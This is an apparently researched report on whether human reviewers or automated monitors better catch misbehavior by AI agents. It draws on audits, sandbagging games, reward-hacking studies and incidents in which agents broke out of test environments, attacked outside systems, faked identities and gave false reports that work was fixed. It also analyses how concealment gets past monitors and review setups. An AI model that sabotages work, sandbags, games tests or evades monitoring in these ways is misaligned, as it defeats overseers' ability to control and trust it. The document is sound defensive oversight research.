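A concealer who must get past both a person and a program may have to fool the program less often in order to fool the person more often. Suppose an attack aimed only at the program gets 90% of cases past it and 20% past the person. If the two make errors independently, 18% of cases get past both. An attack aimed at both might get 50% past each, in which case 25% get past both if errors are independent, and up to 50% if the same cases fool both. The joint attack does better in this example. If it got only 40% past each, it would do worse with independent errors, because only 16% would get past both.

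Three results suggest that one detector can still catch deception that fools another. In one version of the rewriting experiment, Kleinberg and colleagues had a language model make invented stories more convincing to people by adding details that nobody could check. People could not tell the rewritten stories from true ones, but the better of the two classifiers had an AUC of 0.85 on them, up from 0.79 on the unaltered stories, though the difference could be due to chance.

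Wachowiak and colleagues added a second AI model, called a warden, to some of their conversations. It read along and privately warned the person if the adviser seemed manipulative. The adviser's success rate fell from 65.4% to 30.4%, even though the warden was a weaker model than the adviser. The warnings also made people follow good advice from honest advisers 8.6 percentage points less often. The adviser was trying to persuade the person, so the results may not hold for an adviser that also tries to hide its manipulation from the warden.

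The third result comes from models alone. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained small models to act as prosecutors in cases from a historical London court and persuade a juror model to convict. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could identify invented claims. With a skeptical juror, one prosecutor went from about one invented claim per case to more than six during training. It became much more persuasive, but a fixed version of the model, asked to check claims against the evidence, recognized the later inventions more easily. Training had rewarded the prosecutor for convincing the juror but not for getting past a fact-checker.

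None of these experiments trained a concealer against a person and a program together. The closest example is the misleading images built with robust networks, because a single alteration could fool both the network and most people. There was no trade-off between fooling one and fooling the other because both relied on some of the same features. A concealer therefore has the most to gain from trying to fool both when the program's judgments closely resemble a person's.

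## Do people or automated monitors catch more misbehavior by AI systems?

AI companies increasingly use AI agents for their own research and engineering, and use other AI models to monitor those agents. Only a few studies allow a comparison between people and automated monitors, and the results are mixed. In one audit, a researcher identified three sabotaging models, while the automated report had exposed only one. In a test with models built to mislead their examiners, a human team got most of its verdicts wrong. People and models usually agree about whether an AI system has cheated on a task, but less often on hard cases.

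### How companies watch their agents

GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes how OpenAI and Anthropic monitor AI agents. A monitor reads transcripts of the agents' work, judges how suspicious each one looks and flags some of them. Further filters may discard some of these, and human reviewers read the rest, decide whether the behavior is concerning and choose a response. This is called offline monitoring because it happens after the agent has acted, so it cannot stop the action.

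Automated monitors do the first review because agents produce far more text than people can read. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Three outside investigators then spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. The investigators found about 1,300 relevant transcripts, which Semafor compares in length to 10,000 novels, so they used AI to analyze the material.

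Misconduct has to get through every stage of this process before anyone responds to it. Let c be the share of misconduct that occurs in activity the company monitors, m the share of this that the monitor flags, f the share of those flags that survive the filters, and h the share of the remaining cases that reviewers recognize. Then

overall detection rate = c · m · f · h

If c is 99% and the other three rates are 90%, 80% and 85%, the company catches 61% of the misconduct. Reviewers see only the cases sent to them, so they can dismiss false alarms but can't catch misconduct in the other cases.

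Companies estimate some of these rates with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to contain the kind of harm a hostile model might do. GovAI notes that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag such transcripts (m), but not how many reach a reviewer (m · f). It asks companies to publish that figure, along with the share of activity they monitor, the share of attacks that reviewers escalate, and the time between an attack and its detection. Rates measured with synthetic attacks mean little unless those attacks resemble real ones.

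### Three saboteurs in an Anthropic audit

Anthropic audits new Claude models before release, partly by having another AI system, called an auditing agent, test them for bad behavior and report what it finds. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested whether a lighter version of that audit would expose a model that sabotages Anthropic's work.

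The researchers started with a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had extra knowledge of Anthropic's internal projects. They trained three saboteurs from it, using transcripts of a model that had been told to sabotage tasks related to Anthropic. Before training, they removed those instructions and the model's private planning from the transcripts. One saboteur trained on examples of blatant sabotage. The other two trained on examples from a model told to sabotage subtly, although some of its sabotage was still blatant. One of these two also trained on invented documents that gave Claude a motive. The audit also included two benign models: the starting version and a copy trained on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow.

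The auditing agent, Petri, tested the models in simulated situations based on about 700 starting instructions, which produced about 2,100 transcripts. It summarized each transcript, scored it for several kinds of bad behavior, and produced an overall report and average scores for each model. Sam Bowman, a member of the research team who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

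Bowman classified all five correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model. The agent's report and averages exposed only the saboteur that had learned from blatant examples. Bowman caught the other two by reading the transcripts the agent had scored as most concerning. In one transcript from the audit, a model had to repair a crashing program that checked AI outputs for signs of deception. It made the program's detection functions return nothing, then said the program was fixed. In another, a model mentioned its hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic in its written reasoning.

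The agent's summaries and scores for single transcripts almost always identified the sabotage correctly, but it lost this information when it combined thousands of them. An average can hide a few serious cases. Suppose 20 of a model's 2,100 transcripts contain sabotage and score 9 out of 10, while the rest average 2. The sabotage raises the model's average by only 0.07, to 2.07. If the other scores have a standard deviation of 2, the averages of two equally benign models would typically differ by about 0.06 by chance. But someone who sorted the transcripts by score would see the sabotage immediately.

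The averages also failed because all five models, including the benign ones, misbehaved in erratic ways more often than Anthropic's released models. One benign model, for instance, gave a false and misleading report when acting as a monitor. Treutlein and colleagues say that misalignment scores alone would have exposed all three saboteurs if the benign models had behaved as well as the released Sonnet 4.5. Bowman could tell a strange model from a hostile one by reading what each had done. High scores for "bizarre" behavior were a good guide to which transcripts to read.

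The audit is good evidence that a person improved on this agent's conclusions, but weaker evidence that the task required a person. Bowman relied on the agent to create the situations and rank the results. A program that sent the highest-scoring transcripts to a second AI model might have done as well, but the experiment did not test one. The sample was also only five models, so coin tosses would get every answer right about one time in 32.

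The audit also provides little evidence about concealment, because the researchers did not train the saboteurs to evade detection. A model that noticed it was being tested could behave well throughout the audit. A model that only underperformed slightly would leave no single incriminating transcript for a person to find. An auditor would have to compare its average performance across many tasks with what it should be able to do, and Treutlein and colleagues had not seen their auditing agents do this effectively.

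### A human team misled by sandbagging models

Sandbagging means concealing one's abilities during a test. A model that sandbags could appear too weak to be dangerous and be released with fewer safeguards than it needs. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) staged a contest at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) to test whether examiners could detect sandbagging.

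A red team of three or four people prepared two models that sandbagged and three benign ones. A blue team of the same size had to say which models were sandbagging and on which tests. The red team could design the sandbaggers to escape the blue team's methods and the benign models to look suspicious. To win, the blue team had to be at least 90% confident that each sandbagger was sandbagging and at most 50% confident that any benign model was. It also had to give evidence that a referee could follow.

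The blue team first spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes of the models' internal activity. It classified one of the five models correctly, while calling every model benign would have gotten three right. The team missed one of the two sandbaggers and accused all three benign models of sandbagging.

The team had relied too heavily on transcripts and prompting, which made the benign models look like sandbaggers. The probes correctly indicated deception in one sandbagger across many of the tests, but they also raised false alarms on benign models. The team found the probes' output hard to interpret and had no good way to check it, so it did not know when to trust the probes over the transcripts.

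In a second phase of 80 person-hours, the blue team could also train the models. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of both sandbaggers, including the one the team had missed. But training sometimes improved benign models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. By the end, the team had classified two of the five models correctly.

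| | Anthropic's audit (Treutlein and colleagues) | AISI's game (Taylor and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 3 saboteurs, 2 benign | 2 sandbaggers, 3 benign |
| Did their makers try to mislead the examiners? | No | Yes |
| Examiners | One person with an auditing agent | Three or four people with several tools |
| Time | 2 hours | 160 person-hours, then 80 more |
| Correct verdicts | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5, then 2 of 5 |

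The most obvious explanation for the difference is that the red team was trying to fool the blue team. In a trial game where the red team made little effort to do so, reading transcripts and trying prompts mostly worked, although the blue team still missed one sandbagger. But the two experiments also involved different kinds of misbehavior. Deleted files or disabled safety checks are visible in a transcript, whereas a deliberately wrong answer looks like any other wrong answer.

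The game shows that information from inside a model can be right when the model's visible behavior misleads people, but it does not show that a probe would beat people. No probe competed alone, and one that accused benign models would also have failed to meet the conditions for winning. The trial and final games involved only one blue team and ten models, too few to estimate how often such teams would fail. The red team also trained the sandbagging directly into the models. A model that decided for itself to sandbag might reveal its plan in its written reasoning, making it easier to catch, or it might adapt to the examiners' methods.

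On sabotaged research code, 31 people with AI assistance did slightly worse than the best model, with an AUC of 0.68 against 0.77.

Sandbagging has not become easier to detect in newer models. In the system card (safety report) for GPT-6 Astra, quoted by the AI publication Transformer, OpenAI wrote that if the model tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it." Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, is "very worried" that Astra already does this on safety-related tasks it dislikes. This is only a suspicion, but the system card implies that OpenAI could not easily rule it out.

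### OpenAI's monitor and its employees' reports

OpenAI has made a limited comparison between its internal monitor and people. It said in 2026 that the monitor had flagged everything employees independently reported, along with other cases they had not reported. The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, which read what the agents saw and did as well as their written reasoning. OpenAI said the monitor covered 99.9% of the company's internal coding traffic.

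GovAI objects that catching everything employees report is weak evidence of a monitor's effectiveness if employees notice only obvious misbehavior. Suppose employees reported 20 cases and the monitor flagged all of them. If those cases were a random sample of all misbehavior, one could be 95% confident that the monitor catches at least 86% of it. But suppose there were 1,000 cases, 50 of them blatant, and employees reported only blatant ones. A monitor that caught every blatant case and a tenth of the subtle ones would still flag everything employees reported, while catching only 145 of the 1,000 cases.

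The additional cases suggest that the monitor finds more than employees do in practice, but they are weak evidence that it has better judgment. The employees had not been asked to read the same transcripts and reported what they happened to notice during their own work.

OpenAI said in 2026 that it had not yet detected any real sabotage, scheming or sandbagging by its internal coding agents. It had mostly found agents working around restrictions to finish a task. These findings don't show whether the agents did nothing worse or the monitor missed it.

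In later reports, OpenAI says it introduced monitoring of everything Astra and similar models do inside the company, including their written reasoning. Anthropic reports that monitoring of internal use caught rare cases in which its model Mythos 5.1 got around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. Automated monitoring therefore finds real misbehavior, but a list of caught cases doesn't show what share of misbehavior it catches.

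### How often model judges and people agree about cheating

More direct comparisons exist for reward hacking, which means cheating a test instead of doing the task it was meant to measure. For example, a programming agent might write the expected answers into its code to pass the tests without solving the problem. Researchers often use a language model to judge whether this has happened, then ask people to check some of its verdicts.

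Raw agreement can be misleading when one verdict is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance)/(1 − agreement expected by chance)

A κ of 0 means that two judges agree no more often than chance would produce, and 1 means that they always agree.

For *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026), two people each labeled 120 items using the same instructions as the model judges. Some labels recorded whether a model had cheated, and others recorded whether its instructions or written reasoning described the cheating. The model judges agreed with the people on 88% of labels (κ = 0.76), and the people agreed with each other on 93% (κ = 0.85). With so few items, the five-point difference could be chance. On cases like these, replacing a person with a model would change few verdicts.

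*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave seven AI agents data-analysis tasks with a planted shortcut that raised the score on a visible test but failed on a hidden one. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 then judged 1,258 runs for cheating and agreed on 93.6% of them (κ = 0.87). Agreement was weaker on a task whose data contained no pattern to learn, so that any real success on the visible test had to come from fitting that test's particular answers. The two models still agreed on 86% of those runs, but κ was only 0.52, because both rarely found cheating there and would have agreed on about 72% by chance.

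On 25 deliberately difficult runs, two models each matched the human verdict only 19 times. The models agreed with each other on 23 runs, and their shared verdict matched the human one on 18, so five of each model's six disagreements with people were on the same runs. If the models' errors had been independent, they would have shared only one or two. Agreement between two models is therefore weak evidence that both are right.

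The 76% match doesn't measure the models' overall accuracy, because the researchers chose hard runs. The human labels, which served as the truth, could also be wrong. The hidden test offers a partial check. On tasks scored by accuracy, the median drop from the visible to the hidden test was 25 percentage points for runs the models judged to be cheating and 0.5 points for the others. But the models saw the hidden scores before they gave their verdicts, so the gap mainly shows that they used those scores consistently.

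Unclear rules seem to cause many of the disagreements between human reviewers and automated monitors. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) gave agents 154 programming problems in a workspace where they could read and edit the tests. Nine of the problems were ambiguous, for instance because several answers were correct but the tests accepted only one. The researchers compared several models' verdicts with their own review of solutions by OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. GPT-5 made one error on the 290 solutions to clear problems and four on the 18 solutions to ambiguous ones. The researchers say most of GPT-5's verdicts on the ambiguous problems were defensible, even where they had marked them wrong.

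This comparison measures false alarms better than misses. The researchers reviewed every solution that an automated method had flagged, but they only spot-checked the rest and assumed that the ones they didn't check were honest. Any cheating that every automated method missed would therefore probably have counted as honest work. A person reading all 308 solutions may or may not have found more cheating.

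METR's collection avoids part of this problem because people read ordinary transcripts too. Contractors and staff reviewed 2,690 transcripts of agents working on software and research tasks and found 1,014 benign. The best monitors reached an AUC of 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging. At a 5% false alarm rate, they caught 80% to 90% of the bad transcripts. Reviewers could check that share of false alarms in a small collection, but not across all of a large company's transcripts.

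The sandbagging score also comes from easier material than the AISI game. METR found no natural sandbagging in its existing transcripts, so it instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sandbag, and many of the resulting examples were obvious. The monitors' success depended heavily on reading the model's written reasoning, because its answers often showed no sign of sandbagging. Access to the reasoning made little difference for reward hacking, since an agent that cheats usually has to do so in code that the monitor can read. METR adds that no monitor is likely to detect some kinds of sandbagging from a transcript.

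Monitors also vary a great deal. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 3,010 examples, half of them misbehavior and half benign responses to the same requests. Models that missed less misbehavior tended to raise more false alarms, so part of the difference between them was how readily they flagged responses. The researchers also trained a small model on more than 150,000 examples of known misbehavior. It got better at detecting similar cases, but not reliably better at detecting unfamiliar strategies. Lie detectors and deepfake detectors had the same weakness. *AutoMonitor-Bench* did not test whether people would have recognized the unfamiliar strategies.

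### Alarms and human decisions in two real incidents

In the Hugging Face break-in, an automated tool raised an alarm two weeks before the agents compromised the company's systems, and people decided to let the test continue. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. The agents were supposed to have no direct access to the internet, but they could download software through an internal service, which they began using to leave messages for one another.

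Around May 26, an internal team at OpenAI had already observed an agent using the improvised message board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access. On June 27, a security tool flagged an agent scanning the research network for ways into other machines. Responders traced the activity to the test and the message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports this decision.

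On July 5, after the agents overloaded the software service, another alert led responders to discover that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI took that copy of the service offline, blocked the flaws it had found and resumed the tests on July 7. The next day, agents found another way onto the internet. They broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13, and OpenAI did not detect related suspicious activity until July 19.

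The automated tools had detected signs of trouble, so the delay came largely from how people interpreted and passed on what they knew. OpenAI says the importance of the message board was not apparent to the leaders responsible for incident response, and that some early signals could have led to a faster response. It also says the safeguards on its released products would have flagged the agents' behavior as unsafe. However, OpenAI reached that conclusion in hindsight, and it had switched off some safeguards so the test would measure the models' full abilities.

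People did better in an incident at AISI later that month. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents taking a security test had permission to use the internet but targeted real people and organizations. One tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used several invented identities to press the maintainer to approve it. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who was also suspicious opened it only in an isolated environment.

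The agent aimed this deception at people and failed, whereas rewriting a story to fool human readers usually worked in the lie-detection experiments. The maintainer had an advantage over those readers, because accepting code from strangers is a familiar risk and a reviewer can refuse it without proving bad intent. Still, this is one attempt, and AISI says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

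AISI learned of the incident from an automated alert. On July 28, its general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and stopped all the runs within an hour. As with the XZ backdoor, a side effect revealed the activity, since the monitoring was not checking for an agent that deceived people. The misbehavior had begun three days earlier, and AISI had no live monitor on the test.

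To find out how far the problem went, AISI combined automated scanning of the transcripts with expert reading. It found 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of the 122 runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI is now checking its past tests for similar behavior that nobody noticed at the time.

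## How should human and automated monitors be combined?

A company can have people and automated monitors judge AI agents' transcripts separately, or have people review only what a monitor flags. Judging separately catches more misconduct and is more reliable when concealment fools either the people or the monitor, but it requires far more reading and raises more false alarms. Experiments support pooling judgments that people and models made independently. Showing people a model's answer first tends to make them repeat its mistakes.

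### What a second detector adds

The value of a second detector depends on how good it is and how often both detectors are wrong about the same cases. Suppose each detector gives every case a suspicion score, the scores follow bell curves of equal width, and the detectors' sensitivities (d′) are d₁ and d₂. A score's error is its distance above or below the average for cases of the same kind, concealed or ordinary. If r is the correlation between the two detectors' errors, the best weighted sum of their scores has a sensitivity d, where

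d² = (d₁² + d₂² − 2·r·d₁·d₂)/(1 − r²)

Take a monitor with a d′ of 1.5 and a person with a d′ of 1.0. If their errors are independent (r = 0), the combination reaches 1.80, which raises the AUC from the monitor's 0.86 to 0.90. At r = 0.5 it reaches only 1.53, and at r = 2/3 it stays at 1.50, so the person adds nothing. The gain always disappears when r equals the weaker sensitivity divided by the stronger one. (Above that point the formula gives a gain again, because the best sum then subtracts the weaker detector's score to cancel errors they share. A company would rarely know the correlation well enough to try this.)

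The best weights change with r too. They are 1.5 to 1 in the monitor's favor when errors are independent, and 4 to 1 at r = 0.5. Using the 1.5 to 1 weights at r = 0.5 gives a combined d′ of 1.49, slightly worse than the monitor alone. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) analyzes this mistake, in which a person counts shared evidence twice. In its mathematical model, advice from a weak AI can make such a person less accurate, and a strong enough AI does better alone than with the person.

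A monitor that sends reviewers a bare alert instead of a score also throws away information. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, calculated the cost for detectors with independent errors. Two detectors with a d′ of 1.0 could reach 1.41 by combining scores, but only about 1.3 if one of them gives just a yes or no. A useful approximation for that case is

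d ≈ √(d₁² + d₂² − 0.3·d₁·d₂)

This gives 1.67 for the monitor and person above, compared with 1.80 for combined scores. Pairing very unequal detectors adds little, since a person at 1.0 with an alert at 2.0 reaches only 2.06. These figures also depend on the person giving the alert the right weight. In the experiments that Meyer and Kuchar reviewed, people mostly gave too little weight to good alerts and too much to useless ones.

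### Two ways to arrange the work

Suppose an automated monitor catches 80% of transcripts containing misconduct, human reviewers catch 70% of those they read, and their errors are independent. If reviewers read every transcript and either can raise the alarm, both miss only 20% × 30% = 6% of the misconduct, so together they catch 94%. If reviewers read only what the monitor flags, both have to recognize the misconduct, and they catch 80% × 70% = 56%.

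If an agent conceals its behavior in a way that cuts the monitor's detection rate to 10%, the first arrangement still catches 73%, while the second catches 7%. The table also shows the reverse case, in which concealment cuts people's rate to 10%, and the workload for a million transcripts of which 100 are bad. The assumed false-positive rates are 1% for the monitor and 2% for people.

| | Either may raise the alarm | People see only what the monitor flags |
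|---|---|---|
| Detection rate, neither fooled | 94% | 56% |
| Detection rate, monitor fooled | 73% | 7% |
| Detection rate, people fooled | 82% | 8% |
| False alarms | About 29,800 | About 200 |
| Transcripts people read | 1,000,000 | About 10,000 |

OpenAI and Anthropic use the second arrangement for the reasons given in the last two rows. Its drawback is that an agent only has to get past the monitor.

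It is generous to assume that people and models make independent errors. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) measured how often they got the same safety-related questions wrong. The correlation between wrong answers was 0.41 for people and a model, and 0.60 for Claude Sonnet and Gemini. This is a correlation between verdicts, so it is not the r in the formula above. If a correlation of 0.41 held for bad transcripts, the first arrangement would catch about 86% instead of 94%, and the second would catch 64% instead of 56%. People would still add something, but less than they would if the errors were independent.

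### Random checks

A company that cannot have people read everything can have them read a random sample, whatever scores the monitor gave. If reviewers read 1% of transcripts and recognize 70% of the bad ones they see, they find any particular bad transcript with a probability of 0.7%. With 100 bad transcripts in the million, the chance that they find at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.007)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 50%

They would have to read about 4% of all transcripts to raise that chance to 95%.

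Random reading is an inefficient way to catch misconduct. Reading a random 1% of a million transcripts takes about as much work as reading the monitor's 10,000 or so flagged transcripts, but it finds 0.7 bad transcripts on average, compared with 56 among the flagged ones. Even a monitor that catches only 10% of misconduct would lead reviewers to 7. Random reading does better only if the monitor's detection rate falls below its 1% false alarm rate, because a flagged transcript is then less likely than a random one to contain misconduct.

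The sample is more useful as a measurement. If reviewers read 10,000 random transcripts and find nothing, the company can be 95% confident that the million contain fewer than about 430 bad ones. That limit assumes reviewers catch 70% of the bad transcripts they read, and it would be far too low if the concealment fooled them as well as the monitor. A single discovery can also lead to others, as one employee's report could in the phishing study.

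### Pooling independent judgments

Postiglione and colleagues tested pooling human and machine judgments on their two sets of deepfake videos. For each video, they averaged the viewers' ratings of how likely it was to be fake, giving more weight to viewers who had been accurate on other videos. They did the same for the detectors, then took an unweighted average of the two results.

| Videos | Pooled people | Pooled detectors | People and detectors |
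|---|---|---|---|
| Standard benchmark | 89% | 87% | 94% |
| Home phone videos | 93% | 61% | 92% |

The gain on the benchmark is larger than the margins of error. On the phone videos, the detectors didn't help, but they did little harm, even though they had half the weight and were right only 61% of the time. Their pooled ratings were far from the truth for less than 1% of the videos, so people's firmer ratings usually decided the result.

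The combined ratings were never confidently wrong, which the researchers defined as missing the truth by more than 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. Single viewers were confidently wrong 19% of the time on the benchmark and 17% on the phone videos. Pooling viewers' ratings reduced these rates to 1.9% and 1.0%. Part of the further drop to zero is arithmetic, because an average of two ratings can miss by more than 0.7 only if both miss by more than 0.4. The combined ratings can therefore be wrong without counting as confidently wrong.

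No video made both the people and the detectors confidently wrong, and Postiglione and colleagues conclude that the two groups' errors were independent. The counts are too small to establish that. On the benchmark, pooled people made 19 confident errors in 1,000 videos and pooled detectors made one. If the errors were independent, they would have coincided in only about one experiment in fifty.

Averaging also has a weakness that could not show up in this experiment, because nobody had designed the fakes to evade detectors. Suppose people rate a fake at 0.8 and a fooled detector rates it at 0.05. The average is 0.425, so the fake passes if the threshold is 0.5. If a high score from either one were enough to flag a fake, the people's score would have caught it. Averaging works best when a failing detector gives scores near the middle, but successful concealment can produce confident wrong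 scores, as it did with the Go program KataGo.

### When people see the machine's answer first

In most systems that researchers have tested, a person sees a program's answer before deciding. This encourages automation bias, a tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when one's own judgment was correct.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. On average, the combination beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations but fell 0.23 short of whichever partner was better alone. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 when people were the better partner, but fell 0.54 short of AI alone when the AI was better.

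One of the pooled studies, by Cabrera and colleagues, tested the same design on different tasks. People scored 55% at spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI scored 73%, and the combination scored 69%. People scored 81% at identifying birds, the AI scored 73%, and the combination scored 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI. If so, human reviewers are least able to correct an automated monitor on the kinds of deception that people detect poorly.

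Work on deepfakes has had similar results. Postiglione and colleagues cite Groh and colleagues, among others, for evidence that people and models can do better together than apart, but that a model's misleading advice can lead people into error. Working with another person can also make decisions worse. *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* describes an experiment in which researchers added visual noise to what one member of each pair saw. Pairs who talked before deciding did worse than the member with the clear view did alone.

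Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that such experiments understate how well combinations can perform. They reanalyzed the studies in the 2024 review and found that only 10 of 74 had told participants the correct answers as they went along. When people received both the AI's explanations and this feedback, the combination outperformed the better of the human or the AI alone by 0.30 standard deviations, though the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. With explanations but no feedback, it fell 0.31 short, and that interval excluded zero. No study had varied the feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies may explain the result.

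Reviewers of AI transcripts rarely get such feedback. They may learn that an alarm was false, but usually nobody can tell them which bad transcripts they passed.

### Assisted reviewers on safety tasks

The most relevant evidence on automation bias comes from Shi and colleagues, who collected judgments from 416 people recruited online in July and August 2026. The 3,957 items came from eight tests, which covered unsafe plans by agents, lies by language models and possible sabotage, among other things. The majority answer of three unaided people was right on 62.5% of items, and Sonnet was right on 65.3%. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored 78.0%, because on 12.7% of all items the majority was right and Sonnet was wrong.

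The researchers then tried two kinds of help. In one, people saw Sonnet's three most likely answers in random order, with a short reason for each, but were not told which one Sonnet ranked highest. In the other, Gemini split the question into parts, answered the ones where its confidence was high, and left the rest to the person. The table shows the accuracy of majority votes among three people.

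| | No help | Sonnet's three answers | Gemini's parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Items Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | – |
| Items Gemini got wrong | 36.2% | – | 21.8% |
| Unsafe plans by agents | 89.7% | 81.2% | 84.9% |

People did better where the model was right and worse where it was wrong, so overall accuracy hardly changed. This is a bad tradeoff for monitoring, because a reviewer is most valuable on the cases the model gets wrong. Listing alternative answers did not solve the problem. On the test about lying models, when Sonnet's first choice was wrong but another listed answer was right, only 11% of the people who picked a listed answer chose the right one. It is unclear from the records whether the researchers assigned people to the conditions at random, so differences between the groups may explain part of the decline.

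These scores are limited evidence about monitoring in general because the researchers kept only tests on which a model scored below 70%. They dropped one test on hidden flaws in code and one on reward hacking because the model already scored about 96%, which would have left people little to add.

A company could also collect separate human and machine judgments and choose between them case by case, for example by trusting the more confident one. Shi and colleagues tested such rules in 260 setups. Even the best rule in each setup scored, on average, 0.3 points below whichever of the two did better alone. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), this approach scored only 0.4 points higher than GPT-5-mini alone (69.3% against 68.9%), partly because the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

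These results count against a common proposal, which Postiglione and colleagues also make, to have software screen everything and send uncertain or high-stakes cases to people. If concealment leads the software to classify a bad transcript as harmless with high confidence, people will see it only if the case is high-stakes.

### How to set up the reviews

Reviewers should record a verdict before they see the monitor's. This takes longer, because a reviewer who does not know which passages the monitor flagged has to read more of the transcript. A possible compromise is for the monitor to mark suspicious passages without giving a score. According to Shi and colleagues, Jain and colleagues found that people relied on an AI more appropriately when they saw its search results and evidence without its verdict. However, if the monitor's analysis of the transcript is wrong, it may mark the wrong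 passages.

The monitor can still influence reviewers who don't see its score if the queue contains only flagged transcripts, because they will know that each one was flagged. They will also learn that nearly all flags are false. Mixing in the random sample of unflagged transcripts used to measure the monitor's misses helps keep reviewers' judgments independent, because they can infer less from a transcript being in the queue.

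The share of reviewers' time that should go to random transcripts depends on which kind of failure the company is worried about. Suppose reviewers can read 10,000 transcripts and 1,000 of those are chosen at random. They lose at most about 6 of the 56 bad transcripts they would otherwise find among the flagged ones. If a million transcripts contain 100 bad ones, the reviewers have only a 7% chance of finding any in the random sample, but if there are 5,000, the chance is 97%. A small random sample can therefore reveal that a monitor has failed on a large scale, but it will usually miss rare misconduct.

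Reviewers also need the original transcripts, because summaries can omit the decisive evidence, as they did in the audit of Anthropic's saboteurs. Reviewers can still use scores to decide what to read first. Dividing a transcript into smaller questions reduces the reading but may leave out the question that matters. Xu and colleagues found that giving people parts of a task improved their accuracy on several kinds of factual question but not on any of three tests of deception. People given the parts seem to have been asked what a conversation was about, and they were not asked whether the AI was behaving deceptively.

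Adding a second automated monitor is usually cheaper than adding people, but two similar monitors make many of the same errors. If each catches 80% of misconduct and either can raise the alarm, together they catch 96% if their errors are independent, but 86% if their errors have the correlation of 0.60 that Shi and colleagues measured between two models. Adding a monitor also adds false alarms. If each wrongly flags a different 1% of ordinary transcripts, together they wrongly flag 2%.

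Prompting a model to make different mistakes may not help much. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) reports that such prompts had limited effect on forecasting tasks. A monitor with different information is more promising, because an agent would have to disguise its traffic as well as its words to escape both a transcript monitor and the kind of network alarm that exposed the AISI incident.

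Companies already test their monitors with synthetic attacks, and they can use planted cases like these to test human reviewers too. Planted cases also give reviewers feedback they otherwise lack, and they make bad transcripts more common, which helps because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In the example, only about 0.8% of the transcripts the monitor flags are bad. Adding 500 planted cases would raise that share to 5.5%, and reading them would take about 83 hours at ten minutes each. Reviewers may also raise more false alarms when bad transcripts are more common.

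The measurements need a fair number of cases. If reviewers catch 35 of 50 planted transcripts, their true detection rate could plausibly be between 56% and 81%. More cases narrow that range, but they don't correct the estimate if the planted transcripts are easier to recognize than real misconduct. Some of the planted transcripts should be ones the monitor is known to miss, because otherwise the test measures how well reviewers catch what the monitor already catches.

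### The case against relying on people

People cannot read most of what agents produce. At ten minutes each, a million transcripts would take about 167,000 hours, or more than 80 people working full time for a year. If a monitor flagged 1% of them, reading only those would take about 1,700 hours. Long transcripts of technical work may need much more than ten minutes, and a company that cuts the time per transcript will probably lower the detection rate that justified using people.

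A reviewer who needs ten minutes to assess an action cannot stop one that takes a second, so human review mostly limits how long misconduct continues. A company could make agents wait for approval before the most dangerous actions, such as changing access permissions. But requiring approval for everything would remove much of the benefit of using agents, and someone who approves hundreds of harmless requests a day may stop looking closely.

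People may also be worse judges than models. Xu and colleagues gave people and GPT-5-mini transcripts from SHADE-Arena, a test of sabotage by AI agents. The human raters' majority answer was right 42% of the time, compared with 58% for GPT-5-mini, which was far from the strongest model available. The comparison covered only 64 transcripts, and the raters were recruited online, so experienced engineers might have done better. On another deception test in the same study, people scored 83% and the model 82%.

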